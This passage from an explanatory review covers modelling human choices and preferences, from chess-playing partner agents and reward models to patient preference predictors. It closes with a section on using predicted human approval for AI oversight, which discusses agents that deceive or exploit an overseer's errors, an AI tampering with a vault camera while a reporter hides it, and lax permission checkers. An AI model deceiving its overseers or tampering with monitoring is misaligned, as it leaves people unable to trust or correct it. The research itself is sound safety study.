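| Tree, hand and brain | 58.0% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Expector, hand and brain | 55.0% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Attuned, hand and brain | 54.0% | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Underestimating the juniors was worse than overestimating them. A senior built for weak juniors plays inferior moves to set traps, and the researchers suspect that these moves backfire when a stronger opponent sees through the traps. A senior built for stronger juniors merely misses some chances.

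An agent has to suit the way its partner plays as well as the partner's strength. When the junior was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the Maia network for players rated in the 1100s, the expector and the attuned agent built for Maia both scored only 44%. An expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, but 43.5% with Maia.

A model of the particular partner can help a lot. The researchers used individual models of two Lichess players as juniors. An expector that relied on the general Maia network for the 1900s scored 57% with one and 53% with the other. When it relied on the players' own models instead, it scored 68% and 66.5%. The tree agent gained nothing from the personal models. The researchers also paired the expector with models of 23 other players, while the expector relied on the general Maia network closest to each player's rating. The median score was 53.3%,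 and the expector's lead was statistically significant for 18 of the 23.

Errors in a model can do more damage when a program plans as if the model were exact. Carroll and colleagues' planning agent worked well in Overcooked when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but the agent got stuck in loops when it used a model trained on different games. A program can reduce this risk by revising its model during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an Overcooked agent that infers its partner's strategy as it plays. When the partner changed halfway through a game, a version that could not revise its first estimate scored notably lower in the second half.

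All the juniors in Hamade and colleagues' experiments were programs, even those that imitated particular people. The senior that scored 68% had a perfect model of its partner, but even a good model of an individual fails to predict many of a real player's moves. People also learn how a partner behaves, which Maia cannot do. In Overcooked, training with a human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

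## From predicted choices to preferences

A good teammate needs to know what a person will do next, but an assistant acting on the person's behalf needs to know what the person wants, which may be different. Half the weak players in the invented position capture with the queen, but none of them wants to lose it. A model can predict the capture perfectly without containing any information about whether it was a mistake.

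### The noisy-choice model

The usual way to get from choices to preferences is to assume that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·u(a))

Here u(a) is the *utility* of option a, or how much the person values it, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best option. This is the quantal response model mentioned earlier, and computer scientists call a person who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*. With two options it reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*, as *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes:

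P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

The Elo formula has the same shape, with ratings in place of utilities.

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee on 73% of mornings. At least three descriptions of her fit equally well.

| β | Utility of tea minus utility of coffee | Predicted share of tea | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She slightly prefers tea and chooses fairly reliably |
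| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | She strongly prefers tea but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less |

The prediction depends only on the product of β and the utility gap, which is 1 in every row. Watching her for another year would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct.

The difference between the first two rows is harmless if β is the same for all her choices, because her preferences keep the same order. It matters when someone has to compare her wishes with another person's, or when she is more careless in some situations than in others. The third row reverses her preference. Researchers sensibly exclude it by assuming that β is positive, but nothing in her record of choices supports that assumption.

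Even with a positive β, the model treats mistakes that many people share as preferences. Weak players choose the queen capture 50% of the time and the block 20%. With β = 1, the capture's utility must therefore exceed the block's by ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, so an observer who did not know the aim of chess would conclude that these players prefer to lose their queens.

### Why a perfect prediction does not help

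*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It models a person as a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R). The argument assumes an observer who already knows π exactly and can predict every action in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

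Their first proof, which takes one line, pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always outputs π, the person's actual policy. This pair reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant then does for this person, the result will fall short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

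Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually reject silly ones, does not rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd pairs.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
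| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they want least |

A program that already contains π needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to produce π, so no explanation can be much shorter than these. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no code, so for every sensible explanation there is another, about as simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

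The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate this effect from how much they like each. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

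### Assumptions, statements and known goals

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their result therefore does not rule out inferring preferences, provided that someone supplies such assumptions.

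Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Assumptions about particular biases are riskier. Some programs assume that people plan only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. If a student watches films every evening, such a program may infer that she wants to study but procrastinates. But she may simply like films, which would lead to the same behavior.

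We could ask her to explain her choices, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework her answer is one more action, which can be explained away like any other by choosing a suitable planner. To treat it as evidence, we have to assume that she is honest and understands herself. They cite experiments in which the order of the questions changed people's accounts of their own values, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even so, if a chess player says she overlooked a check, we learn something that we would not learn from seeing her make a hundred more captures, and assuming that she is telling the truth is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of her biases.

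Chess is the easy case because both players normally want to win. Knowing this goal removes most of the difficulty, since researchers can count any departure from the engine's best move as a mistake. Without a known goal, they could not identify blunders, measure how serious they were, or choose lessons by the score described earlier. They also could not separate skill from taste. For example, a father who lets his daughter win at chess looks like a weak player, and a cook who wants only tomato soup looks incompetent to a partner that values every soup equally.

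In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has the cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either.

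Observing Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help, if her goal stays the same. Examining how she reaches her decision might also help, since one version of Alice estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

The ambiguity becomes more serious if the system can also influence the preferences it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements, then treats the resulting purchases as proof that those people like the products.

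### Choosing whose judgement counts

Developers who train software to recognise toxic comments usually ask several annotators to label each comment and keep the majority's answer. This treats the minority as mistaken, although the disagreement may be about values. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead predicts how each annotator would rate a comment and lets the developer decide whose ratings count.

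The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The network combines a description of the text with a vector for the annotator and vectors for the groups the annotator belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median jury's result as the verdict.

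A small change in the jury can reverse the verdict. Suppose six jurors would rate a comment 0.4 and six would rate it 1.8. Their average is 1.1, just above 1, the threshold for a toxic comment. Replacing one of the stricter jurors with another who would rate it 0.4 lowers the average to 0.98, and the comment passes. The program can search for the smallest change that reverses the verdict, so a developer can see how much a decision depends on who is on the jury.

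On new comments, the individual predictions differed from annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, was off by 0.90, and a version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual. The standard classifier's average error was also much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the individual predictions had similar errors for both groups (0.65 and 0.62).

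The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White members was on average 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that these verdicts are more correct. With their method, someone has to choose whose view to treat as an error and defend that choice, rather than leaving it as a hidden assumption. The method also treats every rating as the annotator's real view, so a rating from someone who misread a sarcastic comment still counts.

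### Reward models for individual users

Chatbot developers infer preferences on a large scale. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit a *reward model* that gives every answer a score. They fit the model using the Bradley–Terry formula with β fixed at 1, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

A single reward model averages people's tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the model gives the two answers about the same score and satisfies neither user. Personalised reward models are meant to avoid this by adding a few numbers for each person, like the player vectors in chess.

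The most careful recent test found no benefit from those numbers. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, calculate user i's reward for an answer as

r_i = eᵀV(w + d_i)

where e is a list of numbers describing the answer, V contains a few directions of taste that all users share, w gives the population's weights on those directions, and d_i is the user's departure from them. Setting every d_i to zero leaves one shared model, so the comparison shows exactly what personalisation adds.

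The researchers studied 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of their choices in new comparisons. A fitted model with personal terms for each user was 3 points more accurate, but removing those terms changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal terms didn't help even for users with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Personalization also gave no reliable benefit in PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries.

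Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find individual tastes by creating artificial users with strong, conflicting preferences. Each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for one set shared by all users. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The differences between real users must therefore be weaker than the artificial ones or take a form the method cannot represent.

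Earlier research on a similar method, LoRe, reported higher accuracy. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers said privately that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures. On corrected data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but correctly predicted only 61% of new ones, fewer than the existing reward model it started from. The chess models of players with only 1,000 games overfitted in a similar way.

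The sign problem also appears in these experiments. When the researchers allowed only one direction of taste, 13 of 1,000 fitted users had a negative total weight, so the model reversed all its predictions for them. The natural interpretation is that these users like what others dislike, but the same numbers would also fit users who share the common taste and reliably pick the answer they like less.

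Other evidence suggests that personal information could matter more when people state what they want. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models given no information about the user chose the right answer 70 to 75% of the time, while a model given the user's criteria did so about 98 to 99% of the time. The benchmark derives those criteria from needs the users had stated, so the gap of more than 20 points shows the potential gain from having the criteria, not how much a model can learn from past choices.

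The available records of choices are short. After removing the least active users, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) had an average of six PRISM conversations per person, which contain far fewer decisions than even 20 chess games. Some benchmarks also concentrate on disputed cases. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only comparisons on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. This and other filters left 131 of the 13,383 people in one dataset. A gain on such cases would overstate the benefit in ordinary conversations.

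Narrower questions may need less data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions correctly predicted 82% of the others, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. Part of that accuracy may reflect moral views that most people share.

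### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors sometimes have to treat people who are unconscious or have severe dementia and who left no instructions. A relative or other *surrogate* is often expected to decide as the patient would have, a standard called *substituted judgement*.

Surrogates find it difficult to predict what patients would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 studies that asked people which treatments they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. The studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*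 had a median agreement of 71%, but in one of them, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and do not want it otherwise. The rule could be compared with surrogates only in some scenarios, which were easier than average. In those, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

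Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that large surveys would record people's characteristics, values and treatment wishes, and a statistical model would use this data to estimate what a similar patient wants. Critics objected that this does not respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes their worry that decisions would rest on correlations with race, age or income instead of the patient's own values.

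*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a personal version, the P4. It would be a language model trained further on material such as the individual patient's emails, health records, interviews and questionnaires.

This proposal brought new objections, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) tries to answer. Some critics argue that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. The model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live in that condition, and the family could judge its relevance. Another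 objection is that social media posts give a polished picture of a person. Earp and colleagues answer that people should decide in advance which data to include, and that conversations about future care can be equally polished.

### How accurate the predictors are

The first working predictor based on machine learning came from a group that included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the P4. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers built one model from demographics, one from information likely to be in health records, and one from richer personal information. All three predicted the participants' answers more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

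Even the demographic model beat the partners, so the result supports statistical prediction in general more than the personal version. The question also had only two answers. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, always predicting yes would be right 65% of the time.

Language models have had less demanding tests. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of 50 synthetic patients. The researchers had generated the patients' data from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Using more than ten sample answers per patient improved the predictions little. On its project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the group developing the P4 reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype suggests treatments and explains the trade-offs. If participants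 saw the suggestions before deciding, this agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the interview-based simulations of Americans described earlier, and write that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But 85% is the normalised score. The surrogates' 68% should be compared with the unadjusted score, which is well under 75%, although the questions were different.

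Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. A predictor trained on an older record may accurately describe what a patient wanted several years ago but not what they want now.

### Who decides, and what to predict

Even if a predictor is accurate, it remains an open question who should have the final say. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best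 interests.

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional and to leave responsibility with the family and doctors. Critics doubt that the family would remain free in practice, because a grieving daughter may find it hard to reject a prediction presented as her father's wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that disagreeing with the prediction could prompt her to examine whether she is following his wishes or her own, but they acknowledge that it could also add to her distress.

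One suggestion that avoids much of this conflict is for the program to draft a person's instructions while they are still well, so that they can correct and approve the draft. The prediction would no longer stand in for consent, and every correction would show where the model was wrong.

Another question is what the AI should predict. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Even a correct answer may not be one that others should act on. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient who would have refused an intravenous drug because of a morbid fear of needles. They do not want the P4 to reproduce that refusal, because its purpose is to find the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values.

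A model trained to predict decisions would predict the refusal, and would be correct by the usual measure. To overrule the refusal, someone has to judge that the fear is an obstacle to the patient's preferences rather than one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this judgement cannot be inferred from behaviour. The available tests do not check it either, because they only compare predictions with the choices people say they would make. A program could score perfectly without identifying the values behind those choices.

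## Using predicted human judgement for oversight

AI agents can take far more actions than a person has time to check. People could use models of human decisions to keep them under control in two ways. In *approval prediction*, a model estimates whether a particular overseer would approve each action, including actions the overseer never sees. In *imitation*, the agent acts only as a trusted person would in its place.

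### Acting on predicted approval

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Because Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself, he can oversee many agents at once. The prediction can also be of how Hugh would rate the actions if he had hours to think about each small step, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in an agent's goals. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly too, but it will have no reason to hide the problem unless Hugh approves of hiding it.

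The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to Hugh. If Hugh were one of the weak players in the invented chess position, Arthur might well capture with the queen. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate smaller choices, such as which continuations to examine.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a collapse −100 and an unnecessary detour 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01 and the detour about 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour.

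An agent that tries to maximise the rating Hugh eventually gives could benefit from deceiving him. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains that an approval-directed agent is supposed to avoid this by judging each plan by what Hugh would think of it now. Hugh would object to a plan to brainwash him, so the plan scores badly, even though he would praise it after being brainwashed. The paper defends approval-directed agents but not the training methods Christiano proposed for them (IDA).

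However, no person could evaluate the billions of plans such an agent might consider, so it would need a learned substitute for Hugh. The essay leaves open what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from his. The substitute would also share the gaps in Hugh's knowledge, which would make it a poor judge of plans that rely on physics he has never heard of.

### When a perfect predictor is not enough

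Approval prediction can fail even if it predicts the overseer perfectly. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are sound. The overseer approves those 10 and wrongly approves 2% of the other 990, which is about 20. A perfect predictor would approve the same actions, so about two-thirds of its approvals would also be wrong.

This is still much better than no checking, which would let through all 990 unsound actions. But the predictor's accuracy can't reveal the 20 bad approvals, because it measures agreement with the overseer who made them. A useless model that rejected everything would still match 97% of the overseer's decisions.

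The problem gets worse when the agent uses predicted approval to choose or improve its proposals.

| How the agent uses the predictions | Sound actions approved | Unsound actions approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to check its proposals | 10 | 20 | 66% |
| To make unsound proposals more convincing, so that 20% pass | 10 | 198 | 95% |
| To carry out only the top-rated proposal, which is unsound | 0 | 1 | 100% |

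The last row is plausible because an unsound plan can appear to achieve more than one that would actually work. If the overseer rates just one of the 20 misleading proposals above all the sound ones, the agent will choose it. A high rating can come from a good action or from a large error by the overseer, and the harder an agent searches for high ratings, the more such errors it finds, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

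Christiano acknowledges that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano proposes that approval should also guide the agent's internal steps. Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his judgement, so the agent would not carry one out. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

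### What is true and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos the model rates highly. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

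To predict that video correctly, the AI's network probably has to represent the tampering somewhere inside. The researchers therefore consider adding a second output, called a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can provide reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers:

- A *direct translator* finds the answer in the network's own representation of what happened in the vault.
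- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

The two reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened. When the AI tampers with the camera in a way that people cannot detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people label 1% of the videos wrongly, a perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 99%. Choosing the reporter that best predicts people's answers would therefore select the wrong one.

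### Better judgement and referrals

One reply is to predict what the overseer would conclude after more thought. If careful study cut the share of unsound actions that the overseer approves from 2% to 0.1%, about 1 in 11 approvals would be wrong instead of 2 in 3. But the predictor would need to learn from examples of careful study, which take a lot of work to produce. Christiano also warns that very long reflection could change a person's priorities in surprising ways, so he prefers to predict what someone would conclude after a few hours under normal conditions.

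Another reply is to give people better information. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers overlook. The operator can then give the correct answer when a simulation of an ordinary observer would get it wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws, would still match the operator's answers.

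AI assistants could help people understand even more, but training may give the network information with less computation than any assistant would need to explain it to people. In that case, a simulation of the best-informed person would match every available answer and still miss tampering that this person could not understand. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so their argument does not show that assistance would fail in practice.

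A program can also refer cases to the real overseer. In Christiano's proposal, Hugh sometimes makes Arthur consult him on high-stakes decisions even when Arthur has predicted his answer correctly, so Arthur will also ask when it is confident but wrong.

Referring only uncertain cases to the overseer would not help in the example with 1,000 proposals. The overseer would certainly approve the 20 bad actions, so a perfect predictor would not mark them as uncertain. The overseer could more usefully spend the time saved on examining all 30 predicted approvals more closely. If this caught nine-tenths of the bad ones, 12 approvals would remain, of which 2 would be wrong.

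### Predicting particular users and reviewers

Some coding agents already use automatic checkers that allow or block actions on the user's behalf. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used agents on actions that went beyond the user's request. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the agent's tool output explicitly ruled the action out, so the checker had to infer what the user would allow.

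A user's past decisions can help predict which data they would let an AI assistant share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant wanted to share with a tool, participants chose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's decisions, along with their demographics and attitudes to privacy, and had it predict the rest. The language model also received predictions from a second model, which learned from people who had made similar decisions.

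| Information about the user's past decisions | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Decisions on 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Decisions on 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Personal history made a large difference. Without it, the model was less accurate than a rule that always grants permission, which would have been right 69% of the time. With all the available history, the model would still have shared data against the user's wishes in about one in seven of the cases where the user had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers counted only the model's most confident predictions, but these covered only 26% of the decisions, so the user would have to make the rest.

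The test also left out every decision to share or refuse just once. These made up more than half of participants' decisions on average, and they may be harder to predict because the person wanted to be asked again.

Even perfect predictions would have repeated many of the participants' own mistakes. The researchers included some data that the task did not require. Participants shared it 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly saw that it was not. No participant gave the appropriate permission for every type of data.

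A model can also predict when a person will want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an AI agent on 400 web tasks. Participants took over to correct errors, express preferences they had not mentioned, and get past obstacles such as captchas. The researchers trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. After training, the predictions were 61 to 63% more accurate, in relative terms, than before. Users rated agents 37% more useful when the agents asked for help at the predicted moments.

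Some of these models were adapted to styles of supervision, but none to individual people. Guo and colleagues excluded one group of users, who rarely intervened, from the training and test data. The most accurate prediction for such a user is usually that they will let the agent carry on, even when it is making a mistake. Predicting interventions can therefore spare people unnecessary questions, but it doesn't protect users who aren't paying attention from the agent's mistakes.

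The judgement being predicted can also change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Giving each reviewer equal weight produces a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Better code could explain part of the change. But if reviewers are becoming less careful, a predictor that keeps learning from their latest decisions will predict approval for code they would not have approved earlier.

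### Acting only as a trusted person would

An AI that imitates a person does not search for highly rated actions. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Its appeal is that it should never do anything the user would not do. For example, it would not plot to take over the world unless the user would.

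Christiano thinks some obvious objections can be answered. A person can show what they would do in the AI's situation by operating its controls remotely. If the person is bad at the task, the AI can imitate a person working with another AI. The serious problem arises when the AI cannot do what the person does.

In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot takes 10 seconds to stack them, which the person never does, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

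The KL divergence used earlier to keep search close to human play favours a robot that always fails over one that stacks the blocks slowly, even though the person would want slow stacking. If the robot always fails, its divergence from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. Christiano concludes that the sensible fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But that brings back the problem of actions that win high ratings by exploiting the rater's mistakes.

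### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) worked out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* what the cautious imitator described earlier can guarantee. Suppose its three plausible models of the person give two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, 60% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it. It therefore takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10%, and asks for help the other 30%.

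A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a chosen number α times the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight, including itself. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. If the true model of the person starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays in the set, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the person would.

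A second result limits how often the imitator asks for help. If θ_t is the probability that it asks at step t, and there are A possible actions, then on average

Σ θ_t³ ≤ A·(24/w + 12)/α³

Because this sum is finite, requests for help must become rarer. The researchers also prove that events the person would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike earlier theory, these results do not assume that the world can be reset after a mistake, which matters for tasks like driving, where a crash can't be undone.

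But the guarantees are very weak in practice. With two actions, a starting weight w of 1 in 1,000 for the true model, and α of 1 in 100,000, the true model stays in the set with 99% probability, and the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The imitator could ask for help at every step for longer than a human lifetime and still meet the guarantee. Showing it many examples first would increase w, but even with w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the limit is 960 million.

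The imitator asked for help far less often in a small simulation, where it took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of her choices. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, which was about 4% of the clients' requests because most steps involved no client. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may not hold. The true model of the person must be in the original set, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. Someone has to choose α without knowing w. The results about unlikely events require the world to respond the same way whether the person or the imitator chose an action.

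In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter explain why they think six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction are wrong, including one Christiano made in 2016. Their defence applies to systems trained only to imitate people. It does not extend to programs that pursue a reward while staying close to an imitator. Such programs can exploit the imitator's errors.

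### What Maia-2 retains when it plays badly

An AI that behaves like a particular person may have abilities that the person lacks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues examined whether a low rating removes information about the chess position from Maia-2's network or changes how the network uses it. They used their collection of positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

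They looked for 172 chess concepts inside the network. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and others include forks, pins and threats to the king. The network represents each position with 1,024 numbers, z, before it chooses a move. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to detect one concept from these numbers:

p(concept is present) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

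Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from positions where the answer is known. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If a formula this simple detects a concept reliably, the network must contain the information in an accessible form.

The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents a threat to a piece almost as clearly when predicting a beginner's move as when predicting an expert's.

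A probe can detect information that has no effect on the network's choices, so the researchers also tried to make Maia-2 use it. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they separately retrained only the last layer to choose the best move. This layer turns the 1,024 numbers into scores for moves and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. In another test, they strengthened internal features associated with the concept without changing any weights, a technique called *steering*.

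| Rating given to Maia-2 | Best move chosen by the original | With steering | With the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained layer could not add information about the position, because the numbers it received were unchanged. It also did not need training on the low-rating versions of those numbers. A layer trained only at the highest rating still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest. Each layer was specialised, though, and on positions involving other concepts the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer at every rating band except the lowest.

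Steering random features raised accuracy at the lowest rating to only 16.3%, so the larger gain came from the features related to the concept. Together, the tests suggest that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses information it still has, but a real beginner who makes the same move may not have noticed the threat.

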